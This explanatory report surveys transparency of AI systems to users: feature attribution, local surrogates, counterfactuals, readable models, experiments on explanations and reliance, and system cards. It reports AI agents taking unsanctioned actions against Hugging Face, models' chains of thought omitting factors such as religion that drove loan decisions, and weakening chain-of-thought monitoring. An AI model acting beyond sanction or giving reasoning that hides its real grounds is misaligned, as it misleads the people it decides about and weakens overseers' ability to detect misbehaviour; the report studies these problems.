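# Transparency of AI systems to their users: its separate research strands and their conflicts with safety

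## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent to its users?

An AI system is transparent to the extent that people can get true and usable information about how it behaves, what it can do and how its makers built it. Nearly everyone who writes principles for AI asks for this. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a count of 84 sets of ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. But they partly agree only on the word, because people need different kinds of information. A programmer looking for a fault, an investigator studying a crash and a patient reading a chatbot's advice would each find the information the others need nearly useless.

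It helps to distinguish four groups of people. Developers build a system, deployers offer it to the public (often one company does both), and users use it. Decision subjects, such as loan applicants, are the people a system makes decisions about, and they may never see it.

### How a learned model arrives at an answer

Most of the systems at issue are learned models. Developers start with a very large set of numbers, called weights, feed in examples, and let an automatic procedure adjust the weights little by little until the outputs are close to the ones they want. Nobody writes down the rule by which the model turns an input into an output. To run the finished model, a computer converts the input into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplying and adding, and repeats this on the results, often through dozens of layers. The intermediate results are called activations. The last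 layer of a lending model might output the estimated chance that an applicant will default. The last layer of a language model, the kind behind chatbots, outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave mortgage applications to Gemma 3, a Google language model with 48 layers and about 12 billion weights, and allowed it only two answers, A for approval and B for denial. The model computed a score for each letter, and the higher score determined its answer. The procedure contains no written reason such as "denied because of the credit score". Anyone with the weights can inspect every multiplication, but a single multiplication means almost nothing, and the same weights also process sonnets and recipes.

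A model's makers cannot simply look up the reason for an answer, because models develop their own strategies during training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Outsiders have even less to go on. Liao and Vaughan point out in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) that companies keep most of the powerful models proprietary, so other people can send in questions and collect answers but cannot access the weights or the training data. Companies could reverse that business decision, but some opacity would remain because nobody fully understands how the models work.

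### Two people, four kinds of information

A bank's model rejects a man's loan application. A pregnant woman asks a chatbot whether her persistent headache matters, and it tells her to have her blood pressure checked today. Developers encourage this sort of use; Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Adds Features for Doctors, Patients in Health Push* (2026) describes a health product for both hospitals and consumers. Both people want to know whether to accept what they have been told. Research on transparency offers them four kinds of help, developed largely in separate strands.

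One is explanation, an account of why the system gave this particular output. The bank could give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change that would have altered the result, such as a somewhat higher income. Or it could give him a feature attribution, a number for each input's share in the refusal. Either way he learns something he can act on, and he may notice that the bank has his income wrong. He does not learn whether the cut-off is sensible, or how the model treated other applicants. These methods are less useful to the patient, because her input was a few sentences of ordinary prose and a score for each word would not give her a medical reason. She can ask the chatbot why it answered as it did. Its reply will be fluent, but it is generated in the same way as any other text, and Liao and Vaughan warn that nothing guarantees it matches the process that produced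 the original answer.

Disclosure is a statement by a developer or deployer about a system's nature, abilities, limits, data or tests. The patient might read in the trade magazine R&D World that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 92.3% on medical calculations in the company's own tests and 61.3% on complex medical tasks carried out as an agent. Figures like these help her decide whether to consult a chatbot, but she cannot tell from them whether the answer she gets is wrong. A model can also score well on one test and have a serious fault that the test does not cover. R&D World also reports that recent models score above 95% on exam-style medical questions, and that in a study of older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models gave contradictory advice up to 40% of the time across repeated sessions. The bank might tell the loan applicant only that a model made the decision,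 or it might disclose approval rates for different groups. He might come to suspect discrimination from those rates, but he still would not know why the bank refused him.

Many chatbots now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the patient can read it, she may discover that the model took her to be twelve weeks pregnant when she is thirty-two weeks along, a mistake that no accuracy score would have revealed. The developer decides how much she sees. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared vendors' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI provides only a summary of the reasoning, while Anthropic's settings range from the full text to nothing, with a default that differs by model. The applicant may see none of it, because a bank that used a language model would receive the chain of thought and would not have to pass it on. In both cases, the text may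 also leave out whatever decided the answer.

The remaining strand examines the model's weights and activations instead of its text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a patient and asked for a useful follow-up question. The most likely completions were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but the researchers found activity in the parts of the model that respond most strongly to it. A patient who could see this activity identified would know which diagnosis was behind the question. This method will not give patients that information soon. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed several hours to interpret what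 it captured for a prompt of a few dozen words.

In the loan case, a model's internals can reveal something that its outputs don't. Tripathy and Buckmann built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched in every credit-relevant respect and differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or of White Americans. The decisions showed no bias, but the activations differed between the two groups, and the gap widened from layer to layer almost to the end. When the researchers multiplied that difference and added it back at sensitive layers, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions in some conditions. An auditor would want to know this, but a rejected applicant would learn little from it about his own refusal. The experiment shows what the signal can do when someone amplifies it, not what effect it had on his application, and the researchers could not trace it to any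 specific feature inside the model.

### Who the information is for

Techniques are one way to divide the field. Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, divides it by purpose and gets eight types:

1. A developer sees how the system is working, in order to debug or improve it.
2. A user gets a sense of what the system does and why, enough to predict it in unforeseen circumstances and to build some trust in it.
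3. Society at large comes to understand the system's strengths and limits and gets over a reasonable fear of the unknown.
4. A user learns why one particular decision came out as it did, can check that the system worked properly, and can challenge the result.
5. An expert, perhaps a regulator, audits a decision step by step, above all when something has gone wrong.
6. Monitoring and testing against safety standards become easier.
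7. A user feels comfortable with a prediction and so keeps using the system.
8. A user takes some action that the deployer wants, such as buying a product that came with a reason for recommending it.

Weller uses the word "user" broadly. In his examples for type 4, credit approval and criminal sentencing, the user who needs the reason is the person the decision is about.

The list matters mostly because it distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. Weller suggests that types 1 to 6 are broadly good for society so long as the explanations are accurate and hide nothing important. He notes exceptions, such as a road network in which all drivers lose time once all of them know about an extra road. In types 7 and 8, the user is the audience and the deployer is the beneficiary. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that low income was the main reason for the refusal.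 The letter is type 4 if it lets him correct a wrong figure or appeal. The same letter is type 7 if the bank sends it because people who receive a reason complain less, and he cannot tell from the wording which type it is.

*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) argues that such conflicts are fundamental. A deployer wants more usage, a data owner wants to protect trade secrets, a user wants to judge whether the system deserves trust, and no single arrangement satisfies them all. Owners, developers and deployers choose what to reveal, without lay users having a say. The paper proposes a standard that favours the user, under which information should be user-appropriate (understandable in content, style and level of detail), user-centred (helping to explain behaviour the user encounters) and honest, which includes being as complete as necessary. A list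 of training settings, for example, would be honest but would not help the pregnant patient.

Liao and Vaughan similarly want people to judge any form of transparency by whether it helps a particular person reach a particular goal. Someone generating a poem for fun may need almost no transparency. They group existing work into four approaches: model reporting (documents that describe a model, its data and its intended uses), publishing evaluation results, providing explanations, and communicating uncertainty. These approaches do not match the four strands one to one. Model reporting and evaluation results are both disclosure, and "explanations" includes both readings of internals and the chain of thought. They treat the chain of thought with suspicion, writing in August 2023, before chatbots that reason at length before answering had reached the market.

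Uncertainty does not belong to any one strand, but it may be what the patient most wants to know about, because she is asking how likely the answer is to be wrong. Language models compute the probability of the next word, not the probability that an answer is right. A correct answer that can be phrased in ten ways may look uncertain because the probability is spread over the ten phrasings. Liao and Vaughan describe a study in which they and collaborators gave 30 programmers a tool that suggests code. Some suggestions highlighted the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. Others highlighted the words that a separate model, trained on past programmers' behaviour, predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting the predicted edits helped people work more efficiently. Highlighting the low-probability words gave little benefit, even though the probabilities were accurate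 information about the model. The study was small and exploratory, but it illustrates why accurate information is not always usable.

However, fitting information to its audience requires someone to simplify and select it, and that person usually works for the developer or the deployer. Weller notes that a more faithful explanation may be harder for its audience to follow. In that case, the easier explanation most needs checking, but its readers are poorly placed to do so.

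### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and it can be one without being the other.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that a model's stated reasons for a loan decision can omit a factor that affected it. They used 2,500 synthetic applications to produce paired versions that differed in the applicant's religious affiliation, and gave both versions to Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair that differed only by a single sentence about religion, the model rejected one version and approved the other. The chain of thought for the rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable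 concern, while the one for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither cited religion, and a loan officer who saw only one of them would find nothing wrong with it.

One flipped pair might be chance, but across the whole set the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a million times. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, and the paired versions, which a language model wrote, may also have differed in ways besides religion, despite a filter meant to catch this. But an applicant reading that chain of thought would get a convincing account of his refusal that left out a real influence. Such omissions look common. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), 11 models acknowledged influences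 on their answers 20.7% of the time on average by default, and every time when the researchers explicitly told them to.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real grounds. An implausible explanation would at least put the judge on guard. People do not seem to correct for this on their own. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which even unfaithful explanations raised users' trust.

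Asking readers whether an explanation is faithful does not work, because if they knew how the model worked they would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions does not measure faithfulness either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a thought experiment. Imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Usefulness and faithfulness therefore need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a strict standard would fail them all. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)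 still calls measuring that degree an open problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available indirect measures give different results on different tasks and models.

### Three meanings of safety

Arguments about whether transparency helps or harms safety often go wrong because "safety" covers several aims. One is preventing misuse, where people do harm with a system or with what they learn about it. Another is preventing accidents, where the system fails people who use it in good faith, as when a chatbot gives a wrong dose or a car does not brake.

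The other aim is to preserve the ability to notice when a model misbehaves by taking actions its developer never sanctioned. Davies and Bearman (2026) address this aim in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Monitorability is how well a human or automated reader of a model's chain of thought can predict or detect what the model does. In 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI said afterwards that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the actions if it had been running. Davies and Bearman think this safeguard is weakening. OpenAI itself reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

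The same disclosure can serve one of these aims and harm another. If a developer shows everyone the full chain of thought, the pregnant patient can catch the wrong assumption about her dates and prevent an accident. But someone else may find, and could misuse, dangerous information that the model kept out of its final answer. To detect misbehaviour, someone competent must be able to read the text, but that person need not be the user, and Davies and Bearman ask for qualified third parties to have access.

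### Transparency as a means

Weller argues that people sometimes want transparency as a means to another goal and would do better to pursue that goal directly. For example, people ask how anyone can be certain that a self-driving car will perform well if nobody understands exactly how it works. Weller accepts this concern but doubts that transparency is the best way to address it, because engineers could spend enormous effort making the car's workings intelligible when the same effort might have made it safer. Society already relies on safety tests for aircraft autopilots. If a self-driving car passes similar tests and accidents turn out to be extremely rare in practice, it may make sense to let it drive without full transparency. Weller asks whether full transparency with many deaths a year is preferable to less transparency with fewer deaths.

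Put like that, the answer is obvious, but one can dispute whether the tests establish the "fewer", because they cover only the situations tested. Weller's own paper gives the standard example, an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies on its test pictures. An explanation of its outputs could reveal that it relied on whether there was snow in the background. No score on those pictures would have exposed this, and the classifier would probably have failed on a husky in the snow. In the more recent mortgage experiment, Gemma 3 passed a careful test for racial bias. Tripathy and Buckmann then had another language model rewrite the instructions step by step until significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names appeared, without any explicit request for a biased outcome.

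These examples do not refute Weller, who also asks for a record showing that accidents are rare in actual use, which is much stronger evidence than a fixed set of pictures. But they show that his argument depends on failures being visible and countable, and on the conditions of use staying close to those already observed. It is weaker for a new system without a record, or for one that somebody is deliberately trying to make fail.

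It also doesn't apply to one kind of transparency. Weller's list of the types that matter for self-driving cars omits type 4, the reason for a single decision, given so that a person can challenge it. That type matters most to the loan applicant. If his file contains somebody else's debts, he needs the bank to tell him which figures it used, however well the model performed in tests.

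## How are single decisions explained, and do the explanations help people decide?

A rejected loan applicant who was given a complete record of the model's calculation would still not know why the bank turned him down, so any explanation has to leave most of that record out. Researchers have four main ways to do this. They can estimate how much each input contributed to the result, fit a simpler model that approximates the original for cases like his, look for a change to his application that would have got him the loan, or build the original model so that people can understand it directly.

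Much of this work rests on the hope that people will judge a recommendation better if they see a reason for it. Experimenters have since tested this on thousands of people, and on average, adding an explanation helped very little compared with giving the recommendation alone.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

The basic test in feature attribution is to hide one input from the model and measure how much the score changes. The result depends on which other inputs the model already has. To address this problem, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Their method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the players and the score as the payoff.

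Suppose a model trained on loan officers' past decisions predicts the chance that an officer would approve an application, and the bank refuses any application below 0.70. The model uses two inputs, income and credit history. If it knows neither, it predicts the average for all applicants, 0.30. For one applicant, it predicts 0.50 from his income alone, 0.20 from his credit history alone, and 0.60 from both, so the bank refuses him.

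If income comes first, it raises the prediction from 0.30 to 0.50, and history then adds 0.10. If history comes first, it lowers the prediction to 0.20, and income then adds 0.40. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both.

| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| History, then income | +0.40 | −0.10 |
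| Average (the Shapley value) | +0.30 | 0 |

For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i. The term v(S) is the prediction with only the inputs in S known, and s is the number of inputs in S. The difference on the right is how much adding i to S changes the prediction. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are 1/2. With 20 inputs, there are more than half a million sets for each input, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

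Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one share per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares plus the model's average output must equal its actual output. A missing input must get a share of zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. These conditions are sensible, but they don't guarantee that a user will draw the right conclusion from the shares.

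The applicant's credit history moved the score by 0.10 in either direction. Perhaps he has borrowed very little, which loan officers dislike in a typical applicant but don't mind in someone who earns as much as he does. The two effects cancel in the average, so he would see +0.30 for income and 0 for credit history, and would probably conclude that his history made no difference. An input that the model never used could also get a zero, and he couldn't tell the two cases apart. He would have learned more from the four original predictions than from the two shares.

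Another limitation is that the shares explain how far his score is from the average of 0.30, while he wants to know how far it is from the cut-off of 0.70. This is how the bank could refuse him even though neither share is negative.

An input's share also depends on which group's average the applicant is compared with. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the share is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, provided the inputs are independent. The same salary could therefore get a positive share in a comparison with all applicants and a negative one in a comparison with people seeking large mortgages.

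Most models cannot run with an input missing, so to hide one, the program has to fill the gap with values from other people and average the resulting predictions. A common shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee describe, treats the inputs as independent. But incomes and credit histories are related, so some of the averaged predictions will be for combinations that rarely occur.

### Copying the model near one case

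Even a very complicated model may behave simply close to a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in LIME, a method that fits a simple "local surrogate" to the original model. For a program that classifies texts, it works as follows:

1. LIME makes many variants of the text, thousands in a typical run, by deleting random words.
2. It runs the original model on every variant and records the output.
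3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original text.
4. It fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, with a limit on how many words may count.
5. It shows the user those words, with a number for how strongly each one pushed the result up or down.

LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where z is a variant, f(z) is the original model's output and π(z) is the variant's weight. The simple model may be badly wrong about texts unlike the one being explained, as long as it is nearly right about similar ones. LIME uses only the original model's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

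Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. As with the wolf and husky pictures, the problem was not visible in the test score. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

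This is good evidence that explanations help people debug models, but weaker evidence on whether a user can rely on one particular explanation. If the original model's output changes sharply even among close variants of the input, no linear copy will match it, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Someone also has to choose how quickly a variant's weight falls with its distance from the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation adds its own uncertainties, which a user can't see from the final list of words alone. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME produces Shapley values with one particular choice of weights, but that its usual hand-picked weights can break at least one of the conditions that Shapley values satisfy.

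### Finding a change that would alter the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses how a person might use an explanation to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. A counterfactual explanation is especially useful for getting a different decision. A program searches for the application x′ nearest to the real application x that would have scored at least 0.70, and reports the difference between the two. The bank can do this without revealing how the model works.

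A counterfactual may include credit history even though its Shapley value is zero. With the applicant's income unchanged, a longer record of loans repaid on time, for example, might raise the model's output from 0.60 to 0.70. Both explanations would be true of the same model. An advantage of the counterfactual is that anyone with access to the model can check it by submitting the changed application and seeing whether it passes.

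However, someone has to define "nearest", for example by deciding whether an extra £5,000 a year is a smaller change than two more years of repayments. Different definitions will produce different explanations. Usually many changes would work, so a deployer can pick a convenient one. And when the applicant changes one thing in practice, other things change too. If he moves to a better-paid job, he may lose points for having just started it.

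### Models that people can read

All three methods add an explanation to a model that nobody can follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to doing this for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice and healthcare. Rudin thinks explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and wants developers to build models that are interpretable from the start.

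A readable lending model might give applicants two points for an income above £30,000 and three for five years without a missed payment, and approve those who reach five. Applicants could add up their own points and see where they fell short. They would not need a separate explanation, which could be unfaithful to the model. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

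The disagreement is mostly about accuracy. Lundberg and Lee assume that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require opaque models, and says that most people never try to build a readable alternative. It traces this habit to the field's origins in problems such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm. In one of its examples, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

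Rudin's argument seems strongest for problems like the loan, where the inputs are a few dozen meaningful figures and a developer can build both kinds of model and compare them. It offers little to the pregnant woman consulting a chatbot, because nobody knows how to write a points card that answers questions in prose. Simple methods can also produce unreadable models. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a linear model in which thousands of inputs matter.

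It is also unclear whether readable models help their users make better decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews the experiments and reports that using a readable model rather than an opaque one with added explanations had no significant effect on decisions. An auditor or a developer might still find an error in a readable model that would otherwise go unnoticed, so this result does not refute Rudin. But it suggests that a faithful explanation is not enough to make a loan officer decide well.

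### What happens when people get explanations

In a typical experiment, people make a series of decisions with right and wrong answers. Some get no help, some get an AI system's recommendation, and some get the recommendation with an explanation. Haag (2026) pooled the results of 33 such studies in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). To combine studies with different tasks, Haag measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary.

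People who got advice with an explanation did better than people who got advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). In a recent experiment on used-car prices, one standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points of accuracy, so on that scale a gain of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred. People with explained advice did better than people with no advice by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants), but that gain includes the value of the advice itself.

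Even this may overstate the benefit. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment and excluding participants after the fact. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no advice, by contrast, the effect was larger in the low-risk studies. So the benefit of getting advice seems reliable, but part of the apparent benefit of explaining it may come from weak experiments.

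The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately harmful or moderately helpful.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether a person and an AI system together do better than whichever of the two is better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. Whether the system provided explanations had no significant effect.

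Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, it is hard for explanations to help, because the people who most need help spotting an AI's mistakes know the least about the task.

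Most of these experiments used charts, highlighted words or lists of numbers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in ordinary prose on 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. One group saw only this prediction, and the others also read the model's explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

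None of the explanation styles significantly changed accuracy. Participants who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis suggests this did not help because explanations increased people's willingness to follow the model at least as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Following a system's advice when it is mistaken is called overreliance. The extremely persuasive style seems to have partly backfired, since people took longer to decide and followed the model less than with the neutral style.

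Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn SHAP values and counterfactuals into short stories. About nine in ten general users found the stories more convincing than the originals. Readers of the SHAP stories also did much better on objective questions testing their understanding of the model's reasoning, but they were no more or less likely to agree with the model.

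### Studies that found gains

Some recent experiments are more encouraging, though they don't all support explanations for the same reason. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest gain in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI answer that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the answer scored 48.5%, while those who also read an explanation by a language model scored 72.5%, better than the model did by itself.

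They did so partly by catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people with explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Even with explanations, people still answered wrongly in more than half of these cases. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone (37.0% correct), after seeing the AI's answer (49.8%), and after seeing an explanation (48.8%). Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

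In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The gain came from people following correct advice more often, in 74.6% of cases instead of 69.9%. They got no better at rejecting wrong advice, which they did in 37.7% of cases instead of 40.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

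The explanations improved the results by making people follow the system more often, which helped because the system was usually right. A participant who accepted every recommendation without looking at the car would have scored 75%, while no group in the experiment averaged more than 67%. With a system that was usually wrong, following it more often could have made the results worse.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) interpret the whole literature more hopefully in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed and found that participants rarely had a chance to learn. In the typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

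When people had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and when they had both, it performed 0.30 better. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how much to trust the system. For example, they might learn that a medical model is usually wrong when its explanation rests on the patient's age.

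This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 measurements and has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect might be zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else fixed, so the ones with feedback may have differed in other ways. And when Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, explanations still did not improve accuracy. Perhaps 26 decisions, including practice, were too few to learn from.

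Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn little from feedback that is late or noisy. This is a problem in lending, where a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have.

### Why explanations often fail to help

Fok and Weld argue that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system answers that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, people can only trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the system draws the path, they can trace it in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. They catch the system's errors and have to solve the maze themselves only when its path is wrong, so the person and the system together can do better than either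 alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person.

Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Even in the maze, the check is one-sided, because a path that runs through a wall shows that the explanation is wrong but doesn't rule out a valid path elsewhere.

A feature attribution rarely allows this kind of check. If a loan officer learns that income contributed +0.30 to a score, the officer can't tell from that number whether the applicant will repay, even if it is perfectly faithful to the model. The officer may be reassured if the number fits a prior belief that income matters, or explain it away if it doesn't. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to how well people decide, although it still matters for debugging a model or predicting how it will behave elsewhere.

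Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tests from earlier papers. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three, people who saw just the recommendation and a confidence score also outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and already knew the results.

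The later experiments by Cohen and colleagues mostly fit the theory. A reader can follow an argument about a logic question and notice a step that fails, whereas a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check against the picture. Under the theory, explanations written by human experts should also have helped people verify the answers to the logic questions, but people who read them scored only 55.5%. Presumably it also matters how an argument is written and whether the reader can follow it easily.

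The theory suggests that a link to a medical guideline would be more useful to the pregnant patient than a fluent account of why the chatbot gave its advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which might be a loss to someone who had left out an important symptom.

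But sources only help people who read them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, notes that few participants in earlier experiments inspected the evidence behind an answer, even when they were given links to it. They may have been saving effort, which is often sensible. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes how people weigh the work of checking against how much a mistake would matter. For example, someone will look closely at an AI-written email to their boss, but not at a guess about whether a tweet is positive or negative. If this is right, a long explanation could discourage checking by adding to the work.

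Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow good AI advice and reject bad advice. Explanations based on features or similar examples had no effect on this. Some measures that made people think for themselves helped, such as requiring them to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In experiments cited in *Is That Clear?*, people liked these measures less, so a deployer who wants customers to return has little reason to adopt them. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, so the results may not carry over to doctors or loan officers working in their own field.

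The rejected applicant wants to know whether the bank has its facts about him right, whereas all of these other people are trying to decide whether the model is right about the future. He can check the facts quickly if the explanation includes them. The experiments pooled by Haag and by Vaccaro and colleagues do not measure this benefit, because they score the decisions of the person receiving the advice. Their disappointing results are a reason to doubt that explanations make loan officers more accurate, but a much weaker reason to deny explanations to applicants.

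## What are users told about a system's abilities and limits?

An explanation helps with one answer at a time. The pregnant woman with the headache first needs to know whether it's sensible to ask a chatbot at all. That depends on how often the system gets such questions wrong. She can't find that out by using it, because she doesn't know the right answers, so she has to rely on what the developer and the deployer disclose.

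### From datasheets to system cards

Gebru and colleagues took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet describing its operating limits. They wanted anyone who releases a dataset to answer a list of questions, such as why the data was collected and which uses it is unsuitable for. Mitchell and colleagues extended this to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They proposed a page or two stating the model's intended uses and giving its test results separately for different groups of people. A face recognition model might be right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for older women, and a single figure would hide that difference.

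This format suits a model with a single use. A bank could describe its lending model in two pages, with error rates for each age group and a warning not to use it for business loans. A chatbot has too many uses to list or test, so developers of language models began to write longer documents called system cards, which report a model's tests, abilities and risks at release. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and a system card can now be as long as a book.

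### What a patient could learn from one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two products are the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations.

The patient would learn some useful things. The model's knowledge ends in June 2026, so its answers may not reflect a medical guideline revised in July. The quality of its answers varies by language. When it had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

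She would have to search the full document for anything more precise, because the summary gives no figure for how often the model gets facts wrong. The results on factual errors start on page 122. Those on healthcare start on page 198 and take up less than two pages, compared with about 27 for the assessment of the model's own welfare. This may be a reasonable allocation for researchers and regulators, but it seems unlikely that the document was written with patients in mind.

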